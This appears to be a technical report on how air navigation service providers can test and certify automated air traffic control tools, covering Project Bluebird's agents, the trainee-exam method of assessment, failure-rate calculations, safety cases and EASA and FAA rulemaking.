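|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Storms and arrival schedules | Traffic, data link, tools and responsibility | Number of controllers, data link and tools; traffic separately |
| Participants | 6 managers and 4 retired controllers | 5 managers controlling and 2 supervising | 7 controllers |
| Sectors | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Length of a run | 3 hours | 40 minutes | 1 hour |
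| Order of conditions | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
| Most independent machine action | Solving conflicts | Solving conflicts | Accepting requests from other sectors |
| Tool breakdowns planted to test recovery | None reported | None reported | Data-link failures, but none of the support tools |
| Separation losses | 42 | 25 | 7 |

DLR's comparison was better because the traffic stayed the same when the staffing changed. A provider can learn more from NASA's experiments about what happens when several sectors share the same automation. Neither DLR's nor NASA's results show how much of the benefit came from the split.

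A follow-up to DLR's work could test four arrangements: two controllers with today's equipment, two with full data link, one with data link, and one with data link and DIRC. Each would run at 80%, 100% and 125% of capacity. Comparing the last two arrangements would show what DIRC adds for a controller working alone, and comparing the first two would show what data link adds for a pair. The team should skip the 125% runs for the single controller without DIRC if that much traffic proves unmanageable in practice runs. It should then add one unannounced DIRC failure per controller.

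### What a simulation cannot show

Even a well-designed simulation is too short to measure how often rare failures happen. DLR's single controllers had no separation losses in 14 runs, which lasted about 11 hours in total. If an event does not occur in *n* hours, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n* per hour. Here that is 0.27 per hour, or one loss every three hours and 40 minutes. To show that losses happen less than once in 10,000 hours, a team would need 30,000 hours without one, which would take more than ten years at eight hours a day. Researchers can plant failures to test how controllers respond, but this does not measure how often the machine will fail.

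Boredom is hard to reproduce in a simulation because it builds up over months and a visit to a laboratory is interesting. Even so, NASA's participants usually called their workload low within a few days. A team could run some full shifts with light traffic and introduce the only failure near the end, but the controllers would still know they were in an experiment and that something was likely to happen.

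The participants also had years of experience controlling traffic by hand. A controller who has spent five years supervising the machine may be slower to take over, and one trained alongside it may never have built the same skill. Controllers reported losing proficiency when traffic fell during the pandemic, so a provider has reason to expect a similar decline. The provider could measure it by testing the same controllers' manual skills before introducing the machine and every few months afterwards, but most of those tests can only happen once the machine is in use.

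Goodwill can also make a new system look better than it is. People who agree to help with a trial may be more curious about automation than their colleagues, and they have nothing to lose if it performs badly. NASA relied on managers, who may see automation differently from the people they supervise. DLR evaluated tools it had built itself. A provider can recruit participants at random from its roster, include known sceptics and have an outside team choose which failures to simulate without telling the developers.

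## Assessing whether the machine is competent for its share

A simulation with controllers tests the person and the machine together. The provider also needs to know whether the machine can handle its share, because controllers busy with other flights cannot keep correcting its clearances. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tried to assess this by giving software the exam NATS gives its trainees.

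The exam runs in a digital twin, a simulation built from a real system's data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's twin of the airspace over London and much of England, built from records of more than 20 million flights. Developers have used the twin to create five agents, including Hawk and Falcon.

### Why a clean separation record is not enough

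Neither Hawk nor Falcon lost separation in the exam, but the assessor still failed both on safety because they did not always ensure separation. The absence of losses is weak evidence of safety, partly because each agent controlled traffic for only three half-hour exercises. By the rule applied earlier to the German Aerospace Center's runs, an hour and a half without a loss is compatible with a true rate of up to two losses an hour.

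Even a longer exam would leave out the uncertainty about aircraft performance in real traffic because, as Keane and colleagues note, the training college's simulations contain none. For example, slowing DJK0905 by 20 knots no longer keeps it 5 miles from IVB995 if IVB995 meets about 2.4 knots more headwind than forecast. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 knots (an invented figure), the clearance would fail about three times in ten unless somebody corrected it. The team would never see this failure in a simulation where the forecast is always right, however often they repeated the exercise.

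Software can find some of these fragile clearances. Keane and colleagues describe a measure called "technical safety", which projects the path of each aircraft with wide margins for error and checks whether they would all stay separated without another instruction. The twin also measures fuel burn, the number of clearances and whether aircraft leave the sector as agreed. But Pepper and colleagues argue that such measures don't fully capture whether a decision suited the situation, so the project also asks instructors to judge the decisions.

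### Turning the trainees' course into a test

New NATS trainees take a five-month course called Basic. They learn in the classroom and do about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling technique, planning, coordination, communication and human factors, which includes how they cope with their own mistakes. Carvell and colleagues identified 39 course objectives that a practical exercise can test. Written and oral exams cover the rest, such as aviation law.

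In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped adapt the course into Machine Basic Training. They kept safety, controlling, planning and part of coordination, but left out communication and human factors. Their detailed list excludes 22 behaviours and marks three for only partial testing, and some of these matter for safety.

| Part of a controller's job | What the machine's test does instead |
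|---|---|
| Speaking to pilots and checking readbacks | The agent sends text in a fixed format |
| Deciding which pilot to call first | The agent can instruct several aircraft at once |
| Solving a conflict by agreement with the next sector | The exercise fixes the terms of each transfer in advance |
| Handling an aircraft without a working transponder | The twin shows the aircraft as if it had one |
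| Allowing for wind | The team can switch the wind off if the agent cannot handle it |

The omissions are reasonable for research into how software chooses clearances. Whether a provider can accept them depends on how control is split between the controller and the machine. For example, a machine that communicates only by data link does not need to catch misheard numbers, but it may well need to arrange a different exit level with the next sector.

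Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam uses three hidden ones. An instructor watches each run, grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error rarely leads to failure, but repeating it may. A single safety error, however, can severely reduce the grade. A candidate must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass.

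### The grades

NATS examined the rules-based Hawk and the optimiser Falcon in January 2025, and a revised Hawk in August.

| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon passed coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. Hawk failed in January after three aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk had not turned that aircraft in a circle to give it time to descend.

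The developers could work out what to fix from comments like this, but not from a score alone. They changed Hawk to give more priority to exit levels, detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft sooner for climbs and descents. In August every aircraft left at its agreed level.

Part of the improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk may have faced the same ones on its second attempt, after its developers had read the reports on the first. Keane and colleagues report that the college has 12 versions of the assessment, so the project could check this by testing Hawk on different ones. Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as close to a passing grade, but it still lacks the most important competency.

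An agent can also fail because its computer is too slow. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview from the service providers' trade association, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. He blames this limit for the agent's failure and considers the underlying design sound. Even if he is right, a provider should assess the version that will run in the control room, on the same hardware and in the heaviest traffic it will handle.

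### Whether instructors agree

To check how much a grade depends on the instructor, Carvell and colleagues asked at least seven instructors to grade the same 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. They report a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64. Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the runs, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relation. Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole group, from 0 to 1.

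These two figures are really one piece of evidence. For *m* instructors, the mean rho is

(*m* × *W* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

With seven instructors and a *W* of 0.64, this gives 0.58, almost exactly the reported value.

When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, agreement fell far below these levels, so chance does not explain it. Instructors were also about as consistent with each other on the agents as on the trainees. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but 0.59 is moderate for a decision that rests on one person's grade. By a standard formula, averaging three instructors' grades would raise the reliability to about

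(3 × 0.59) / (1 + 2 × 0.59) ≈ 0.81

A provider could do this cheaply by replaying each run to two more instructors.

Both figures describe how instructors rank the runs, but two instructors can rank them identically and still disagree about which ones should pass. Agreement also doesn't show that the instructors are looking for the right faults, because they all learned to judge people and could all miss a mistake that no person would make.

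### Whether the simulated aircraft behave correctly

The exam is also valid only if the twin reproduces the conflicts the college designed. To check this, the researchers replayed trainees' recorded instructions through the twin and compared the aircraft's positions with those in the college's simulator. In the three exam exercises, average errors were 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 miles and 500 feet were unlikely to change the conflicts. Between 92% and 100% of the aircraft stayed within those limits, and the researchers checked the others by hand. Pepper and colleagues found that average errors in the 31 practice exercises were also well within the limits.

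This is good evidence that the software faced almost the same exercises as the trainees. It doesn't show that the twin's aircraft fly like real ones, so Pepper and colleagues tested that separately with a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace, the twin's single best prediction of the rate of descent had an average error of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry-standard model. Even so, an error of 566 feet a minute that lasted two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which exceeds the vertical separation minimum.

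The twin can instead generate a range of possible descents for the same aircraft, which makes it a better test of whether an agent leaves enough margin. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its intended use.

### Mallard, which simulates a plan before using it

A rule like Hawk's can solve one conflict but cause a worse one further along the route. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) proposes Mallard, another rules-based Bluebird agent, which simulates each plan before issuing any of its clearances.

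Mallard needs simpler airspace than Hawk. Aircraft follow fixed routes by satellite navigation, with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to each side. The two outer lanes are therefore 7 miles apart. Since each aircraft should stay within a mile of its lane, two aircraft in opposite outer lanes remain at least 5 miles apart. The agent then works as follows:

1. It gives every aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic.
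2. It simulates the next hour under expected conditions, with different winds and with slow pilots. It also checks what would happen if nobody could contact the aircraft for 15 minutes.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the aircraft's vertical movements, headings and relative speed.
4. It tries the first strategy on a ranked list for that kind of conflict, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes, and simulates the whole sector again.
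5. If another conflict appears, it tries to solve that one too. After three strategies in a row without a safe plan, it goes back and tries a different one.
6. It accepts the first plan that is safe in every simulation. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller. The developers count this as a failure.

The check for lost communication comes close to the controllers' idea of ensuring separation, the standard that Hawk and Falcon failed to meet. Mallard also ties many instructions to events instead of clock times. For example, an aircraft returns to its route once it has passed the other one, so a late arrival doesn't make the plan unsafe.

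The simulations take time. With five strategies for each conflict, the worst case is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 simulations of the coming hour, each under several conditions. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin runs one sector at about 50 times real time. At that speed, simulating one hour takes 72 seconds, but Mallard is supposed to repeat its cycle every few seconds. Mallard rules out many options early, and Kent and colleagues expect most conflicts to have simple solutions. They also suggest using several processors at once. Even so, the project would have to show that Mallard finishes in time when traffic is heavy, because that is when it has the most to simulate.

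Mallard's safety check depends on the accuracy of the digital twin it uses. If aircraft in the twin descend faster than real aircraft do, an unsafe plan can pass the check. The project also intends to examine Mallard in the same twin, so the exam could miss the unsafe plan for the same reason. A fairer exam would use a different model of aircraft performance.

Controllers have reviewed Mallard's logic and found it broadly similar to their own reasoning. Mallard has also resolved conflicts in a few exercises, but it has yet to take the full exam.

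### Comparison with learned agents

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulation and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. This can take thousands of hours of simulated traffic, which is one reason the twin can run simple scenarios at up to 200 times real time. Bluebird has trained an agent this way, but the two rounds of exams covered only Hawk and Falcon.

| | Mallard | Agent trained by reinforcement learning |
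|---|---|---|
| What an assessor can inspect | The strategies, their order and what triggers each instruction | The training and the scoring, but no readable rule for each decision |
| Check on each clearance | Simulation before issue | None built in, but the provider can add one |
| Explanation available | The conflict, the chosen strategy and those tried before it | An estimate of what influenced the decision |
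| Exam result by January 2026 | None | None |

Kent and colleagues argue that learned agents are hard to verify and explain, and tend to issue many tiny corrections that would overload pilots. But Bluebird researchers have found a way to combine these corrections into single instructions.

Mallard and a learned agent differ less in verification than they seem to, because simulating a clearance before issuing it works however the software chose the clearance. A provider could add the same check to a learned agent and block any clearance that failed. The check would not ensure that the agent found a safe clearance in time, but Mallard cannot guarantee that either.

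Mallard has a clearer advantage in explanation, because its developers can trace each instruction to a named strategy for a particular conflict. For a learned agent, Keane and colleagues suggest finding the smallest change to the traffic situation that would have altered its decision. Such an explanation might be that the agent would not have turned one aircraft if another had been 1,000 feet higher. This would show an assessor which aircraft mattered, but not how the agent would behave in a different situation.

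### Shadowing real traffic

In a shadow trial, an agent receives live traffic data but can instruct only simulated aircraft. Bluebird plans to run one in 2026, according to Karp and Iannotta in *Aerospace America*. Data would flow one way, from the control centre at Swanwick to the digital twin, and researchers would compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the article gives no figures.

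As of October 2026, the partners do not appear to have published any results from the live trial. The NATS project page describes the aims but no outcome. Keane and colleagues wrote early in the year that they had recently gained access to live data and were still developing the twin's ability to use it. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* gives 2026 as the project's final year.

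Live data would expose the agent to conditions its developers did not choose. It would have to work with forecast winds, whereas the twin normally recreates past traffic using winds that meteorologists reconstructed afterwards. It would also encounter unusual flights, such as military, police and emergency aircraft, which the project tries to keep out of its historical data. Keane and colleagues propose monitoring whether live traffic stays within the range the twin can represent. The agent could return control to a person when this monitoring produces a warning.

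The comparison with human controllers becomes harder as the trial goes on. If the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller descends, the simulated and real aircraft are soon in different places, and within minutes the agent and the controller are solving different problems. Researchers could reset the simulated aircraft to the real positions every few minutes, but then the agent would never have to deal with the later effects of its decisions. A good trial would include both uninterrupted runs and runs with resets. Neither would show how real pilots respond to the agent, since no pilot receives its instructions.

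### What a human exam takes for granted

The trainees' exam is a useful test for software because its objectives come from the regulator's requirements, its examiners can recognise unsafe technique, and very different agents can face the same traffic. But a trainee who passes Basic must still complete advanced training to become a controller, and Silicon UK puts the whole process at three years. A published assurance case, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, likewise treats the machine's exam only as a qualification for a supervised trial.

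The exam can be short because examiners assume a great deal about a human candidate. A trainee who has never practised a particular emergency still understands that a frightened pilot may need more time, or that an aircraft cannot really have jumped 30 miles between two radar reports, so the college does not need to test this. Software may have no such understanding, and an examiner would be most likely to notice its absence in communication and human factors, the competencies that Bluebird left out. In a mild example, Hawk's rules did not lead it to circle the aircraft that was too high, a recovery that the assessor expected any candidate to attempt.

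A controller's exam pass remains meaningful for some time, but a software update can change how an agent behaves overnight, so the provider has to repeat the agent's exam after each change. A missed fault also has wider consequences, because it affects every sector that uses the same software.

A provider can, however, test software far more than it can test any trainee. At 50 times real time, the twin could run a 30,000-hour test in 25 days, provided the agent can also make its decisions 50 times faster. The same test would take human participants more than ten years. The result would apply only to the kinds of traffic and failure that the twin can produce, and Pepper and colleagues say that the team still has to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand.

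The provider can narrow the assessment to the machine's particular share. A machine that will handle only level flights crossing a sector at night doesn't need every skill in the Basic course, but it must recognise when a flight no longer belongs to its share. The tests could include a pilot who asks to descend because of illness, a transponder that reports an impossible height and a thunderstorm across the route. In each case, the examiner should pass the machine only if it returns the flight early enough for the controller to take over.

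## Writing the safety case for each split

The service provider must use the evidence from simulations and exams to show that the service will be safe. It does this in a safety case, written before the system controls or advises on any real traffic. The regulator then looks for flaws in the reasoning.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a provider wants to introduce software that proposes turns, which the controller checks and then reads to the pilot. The table shows a small part of the safety case, with invented figures.

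| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that must be true if the system is to be safe | Controllers catch at least nine in ten unsafe proposals |
| Context | Sets the conditions in which the claim must hold | One sector, up to 15 aircraft, up to 20 proposals an hour, at least six minutes' warning |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | The trial matched these conditions and used the kinds of error the software makes |
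| Evidence | Supplies the results | A simulation in which each of 64 controllers met one unsafe proposal |

A complete case is a tree of such claims. The top claim might be that the sector is at least as safe with the software as without it. The team keeps dividing it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

Keeping the claim, the argument and the trial result separate helps a reader find gaps. If the provider later allows 25 aircraft in the sector, the trial result is still true but no longer supports the claim. A reader can also accept the result but reject the argument, for example because the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

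### What EU law requires

Under Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic service provider that changes its equipment, procedures or staff roles must notify the authority that oversees it and assess the safety of the change. The assessment must cover the changed parts, their interaction with everything else, the transition into service and how the provider plans to operate when something fails. The provider identifies the hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses the risks, reduces them where necessary and specifies what it will monitor afterwards. It must then argue in writing that the criteria are valid and that the changed system will meet them and continue to do so.

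Normally the criteria must predict that the service will be as safe after the change as before. The provider may accept a temporary reduction in safety if a later improvement will offset it, or a permanent one if the provider can show that other benefits justify it. The change must never create an unacceptable risk.

To argue that a sector will be as safe under a new split as it is now, a provider needs to know how safe it is now. Providers count losses of separation, but probably few know how often their controllers miss a conflict that a colleague or an alert then catches. The provider may have to measure this in simulation before it can judge the automation.

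The authority reviews only some changes. It must review one if the argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider and the possible consequences are serious enough. Software that issues clearances would almost certainly need review, and the provider could not use it until the authority had approved the argument. EASA's *Regular update of the air traffic management / air navigation services rules* (2026) concerns proposed amendments to the regulation, so a team should check the text in force.

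### Calculating a failure rate

Suppose a machine misses 1 conflict in 10,000, and the controller misses 1 in 10 of the conflicts that the machine has missed. If the two failures are independent, both miss

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 conflict in 100,000

Now suppose that a tenth of the machine's misses have a cause that also blinds the controller, such as a wrong flight level in the data that both use. The controller misses all of these and 1 in 10 of the rest, so both miss

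1/10,000 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.9 conflicts in 100,000

The table shows how the result depends on this shared share.

| Machine's misses that also blind the controller | Missed by both, per 100,000, if the controller misses 1 in 10 of the rest | If the controller misses 1 in 100 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 5.05 |

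If the cause of a tenth of the machine's misses also keeps the controller from seeing the problem, even a perfect controller cannot bring the combined miss rate below 1 in 100,000. Giving the controller a separate source of data would then help more than extra training. Over-reliance on the machine also makes the two failures dependent, and a real system could have both problems.

Engineers often combine failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, consider fault trees unsuitable for analysing human performance because they do not handle dependencies and changes over time well enough. A team can still use a fault tree for the equipment, but if it includes a fixed rate of controller error, it should explain why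 that rate would hold when the equipment fails.

Testing the combined rate directly is impractical. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 conflicts without a failure. At five conflicts an hour (an invented figure), that is 60,000 hours, or more than 20 years of eight-hour days in one sector. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 conflicts.

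Fast simulation can test the machine's part. Showing that the machine misses fewer than 1 conflict in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conflicts without a miss. At the same five conflicts an hour, a simulator running at 50 times real time would run them in five days.

Controllers cannot work at 50 times real time, so the team has to test them separately with planted misses. If the controllers catch 29 out of 29, the team can claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 10. But controllers who miss 1 in 10 would catch all 29 only about 5% of the time, so the team needs controllers who do much better than the case requires, or a larger trial that allows for some misses.

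Multiplying the two results assumes that the machine and the controller fail independently, which neither test can show. The team has to support that assumption by tracing which data, displays and predictions they share.

### Arguments for four splits

The same software can need a very different safety case depending on what the controller has time to do.

| Split | Top claim | Main hazards | What the case credits the controller with | Weakest link |
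|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice the controller can check | The sector is at least as safe with the advice as without it | The controller accepts an unsafe turn, or stops searching for conflicts that the software has missed | Catching most unsafe proposals and missed conflicts | The controller's vigilance after months of good advice |
| Advice the controller cannot check in time | The advice is safe enough to follow unchecked | The controller passes an unsafe turn straight to the pilot | Only the errors that controllers caught in trials at the same workload | The software's own error rate |
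| Whole flights run by the machine | Every flight stays separated, whoever runs it | Nobody solves a mixed conflict; flights come back too late or all at once | Separating their own flights and accepting handbacks within a set time | Recognising early that a flight no longer suits the machine |
| A machine acting alone, with an independent safeguard | The machine and the safeguard together are at least as safe as the present service | Both make the same error, or the safeguard blocks a clearance and leaves the conflict unsolved | Nothing during operation | The safeguard's independence |

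#### Advice the controller can check

The argument here is that the software seldom proposes unsafe clearances and the controller usually catches the ones it does propose. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and controllers catch nine in ten of the unsafe ones, 1 proposal in 10,000 leads to an unsafe clearance.

The evidence should include runs that mix unsafe proposals with sound ones at the highest workload the context allows, and runs in which the software misses a conflict. The provider should compare the final figure with the rate at which controllers issue unsafe clearances without the tool, which is also above zero.

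A short trial cannot reproduce a year of nearly faultless advice, so the provider should treat nine in ten as a starting value in the safety case and describe how it will measure the figure again once the tool is in use.

#### Advice the controller cannot check in time

When traffic increases, the controller may no longer have time to check every proposal from the checkable tool. At the 150 proposals an hour imagined earlier, with 30 seconds for each check, a controller who can spend half the hour checking gets through 60 proposals, or 40% of them. If the controller catches nine in ten of the unsafe proposals among those 60, 64% of all unsafe proposals are missed. The rate of unsafe clearances is then 6.4 in 10,000, more than six times the rate in the quieter sector.

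Controllers might do better than this if they check the most suspicious proposals, but the provider would have to show it in a trial. Without a trial that shows this, the safety case should not count the checks, and the software needs the same evidence as if it sent the clearances itself. EASA takes a similar view of AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but otherwise it needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

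The provider could instead limit the software to 60 proposals an hour, so that the controller can check all of them. The limit would then be part of the safety case, and the provider would have to enforce it even on the busiest day of the summer.

#### Whole flights run by the machine

For flight-based allocation, the team must show that the machine separates its own flights, that the procedures resolve every mixed conflict, and that the machine hands flights back to the controller early enough. Fast simulation can provide much of the evidence about the machine's own flights, but testing mixed conflicts and handbacks requires trials with controllers.

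The case should not count on the controller to watch the machine's flights, which got less attention in de Rooij's first trial.

The hardest failure to cover is one that returns many flights to the controller at once. Suppose the data link fails while the machine is running 15 flights, and the controller needs 15 seconds to understand and take over each one (both figures are invented). The controller reaches the last flight after 3 minutes 45 seconds. The machine must therefore leave all its flights on clearances that keep them apart for nearly four minutes without further instructions. This is close to the standard for ensuring separation, which Hawk and Falcon did not consistently meet in their exams.

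#### A machine acting alone with an independent safeguard

In this split, a second program rather than a person checks each clearance before it reaches the pilot. A SESAR research call published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, suggests an automated safety net that would reliably perform "tedious monitoring tasks".

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the machine's clearances is unsafe and the safeguard lets through 1 in 1,000 of those. If the failures are independent, 1 clearance in 10 million is unsafe and reaches a pilot. If 1% of the unsafe clearances have a cause that also defeats the safeguard, the rate rises to 1.1 in a million, 11 times higher.

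Most of the evidence should concern what the machine and its safeguard have in common. Ideally the two programs use different position data and trajectory predictions, and different programmers write them. The team should also corrupt the machine's input data in tests and check that the safeguard still works. The safeguard can follow fixed rules even if the machine it checks is a learned model.

A safeguard that blocks a clearance also needs its own way of separating the aircraft, such as sending one to an unoccupied level, because blocking the clearance does not resolve the conflict. The provider cannot rely on ACAS for this, because ICAO's procedures require air traffic control to separate aircraft as if they did not carry it.

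Approval for such a system is probably far off. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on EASA's plans, the head of training at a flying school says EASA expects 2050 to be the year it approves the first AI systems that humans cannot override.

### A published case for an explainable agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* applies this kind of argument to a learned agent from Project Bluebird. In an imagined trial, the agent watches live traffic in one sector of the London centre and recommends headings and levels. The controller can accept, change or reject each recommendation, and gives every clearance by voice. The case study suggests arguments and types of evidence, but the trial has not taken place.

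The argument's top claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable enough for controllers to supervise it, engineers to correct it and regulators to evaluate it. An agent could clearly explain a dangerous turn, so this claim does not establish that aircraft will stay separated. A provider could use the argument as one branch of a safety case for checkable advice.

The agent is a small neural network with about 8,320 parameters, which stay fixed during the trial. In training, it earned a score for keeping aircraft separated and near their routes, and for not giving too many instructions. The case study proposes four lines of argument.

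| Line of argument | Suggested evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers understand what the agent learned to value | How its behaviour changes when they alter the weight of each part of the score | Proof that the score rewarded the right things |
| Explanations help the controller without adding too much work | Workload and response times with and without explanations | A level of workload or delay that would count as failure |
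| Monitoring detects when the agent is outside the conditions it can handle | Warnings when traffic is unfamiliar, or when the agent expects a low score or is unsure what to do | Evidence that these warnings come before unsafe advice |
| People outside the agent will notice and correct problems | Conditions for starting and ending the trial, records of rejected advice, a safety officer and observers from the CAA | A decision on who may stop the trial |

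The case study itself raises many of these gaps as discussion questions, so it is a good checklist for a team starting on a learned agent. The MAHALO trials also provide evidence against the argument about explanations, because more explanation did not improve controllers' agreement with sound advice.

Live data is the hardest gap to close. The agent trained on complete and accurate positions, but real radar feeds have interruptions and flight plans can be out of date. An outdated position can look like ordinary traffic, so the agent might give a confident recommendation without triggering a warning. The controller could be looking at the same outdated position, so errors like this belong in the shared row of the failure-rate calculation. An explanation of the agent's reasoning would not reveal them, so the provider needs separate checks on the age and consistency of the data.

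The case study also describes the agent as having already completed Machine Basic Training, but the published results cover only Hawk and Falcon. One of the case study's questions is whether a learned agent should take the same exam. A real safety case would need the agent's own grades and the reasons for any failure.

### EASA's learning assurance

Engineers can trace each piece of code in conventional aviation software back to a requirement, but they cannot do this with the values inside a neural network. EASA is therefore developing another form of evidence called learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) describes as the equivalent of the development assurance used for traditional software.

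The evidence is about the data and the training process. Developers have to record where the data came from, check their quality and keep the training data separate from the test data. They must also show that the model works on cases that were not in its training data (generalisation) and when its inputs contain small errors (robustness).

The data must represent the conditions in which the system will work, so the developers have to define those conditions first. EASA calls them the operational domain for the whole system and the operational design domain for its learned part.

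For example, a night-time tool's operational domain might be flights above flight level 350 that have data link, with no more than ten aircraft in the sector. The tool uses a learned model to predict how fast aircraft climb, and the model's operational design domain covers the aircraft types and temperatures in its training data. If an airline introduces a new aircraft type, a flight can be within the tool's domain but outside the model's. The tool then has to detect the unfamiliar type and either use a physical model instead or return the flight to the controller.

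Defining these domains takes judgement. A domain that is too narrow would make the tool constantly hand flights back to the controller, while a broad one needs far more data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining them because developers otherwise have no further guidance.

Learning assurance supports a claim that the model performs as intended within its domain. It can't show that the split is safe, since the same error in a predicted climb may be harmless if the machine keeps aircraft 8 miles apart and dangerous if it keeps them 5 miles apart. Lanzi and colleagues make the general point that the safety of an AI system also depends on the people, procedures and other equipment around it.

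### From guidance to rules

EASA's guidance is not binding, but the agency has begun to turn it into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. EASA says the draft responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation lasted three months.

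EASA told Halldale that the framework would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It would also prohibit safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers could retrain a model offline and introduce it as a controlled change, with monitoring to detect any decline in performance. This rule makes a safety case much easier to maintain because the evidence applies to a fixed version of the software.

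The draft does not by itself change the rules for air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, starts with a general framework and then changes the rules for each part of aviation. The rules to be amended include Regulation 2017/373 and the controller licensing rules. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect the framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

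EASA's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not include the second proposal at the end of May 2026, and EASA's paper for a September conference mentioned only the first. The second proposal had therefore probably not appeared by early September, and a provider still has to build its case under the existing regulation. It can use the draft as a guide to the evidence EASA is likely to request later.

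### HUCAN and the FAA

The SESAR project HUCAN has developed a method for preparing highly automated systems for approval while they are still in design. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a seven-step cycle that examines the system in critical scenarios. Assessors rate the system as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in ten areas, including safety, security, human factors, liability, efficiency and environmental impact. The designers then revise the system or develop it further, and repeat the assessment as the system matures.

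An early check on liability or human factors can prevent an expensive redesign. But the ratings need care, because the method lets the team accept a middling result in one area in return for benefits in others. A provider that accepted a middling safety result would still have to justify the reduction in safety under Regulation 2017/373.

Stroeve and colleagues tried the method on an AI assistant that helps controllers sequence aircraft. They describe the lessons as qualitative, because AI of this kind is still in research and development. The method does not cover generative AI or systems that adapt in service. Using it does not guarantee EASA's approval.

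In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates it, with a separate office overseeing the air traffic organisation. When planning a change, that organisation describes the system, identifies the hazards, analyses and assesses the risks, and decides how to treat them. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) builds on existing processes and industry standards. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes between AI that has finished learning and AI that continues to learn in service. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to remain with people.

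EASA is writing a new framework for AI across aviation, while the FAA prefers to adapt its existing one. Their approaches may still converge, as the FAA belonged to the group that helped EASA draft its proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

### Whether human oversight counts as a mitigation

In a safety case, a mitigation is anything that makes a hazard less likely or less harmful. Developers often list the controller's oversight as a mitigation, but aviation organisations disagree about how effective it is.

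Pilots' organisations put the most weight on human authority. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it opposes rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. Its joint paper with the international pilots' federation (IFALPA), *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), calls for humans to keep full control and accountability.

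Controllers have reason to be warier of that accountability. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) argues that controllers can't reasonably be held fully accountable for errors by opaque automation whose design and limits they cannot influence. It also argues that they should stay active in controlling traffic, because people who intervene only rarely lose the skills they need to intervene well. On this view, a developer who leaves the controller to catch the machine's rare failures adds a hazard, even if the safety case lists it as a mitigation.

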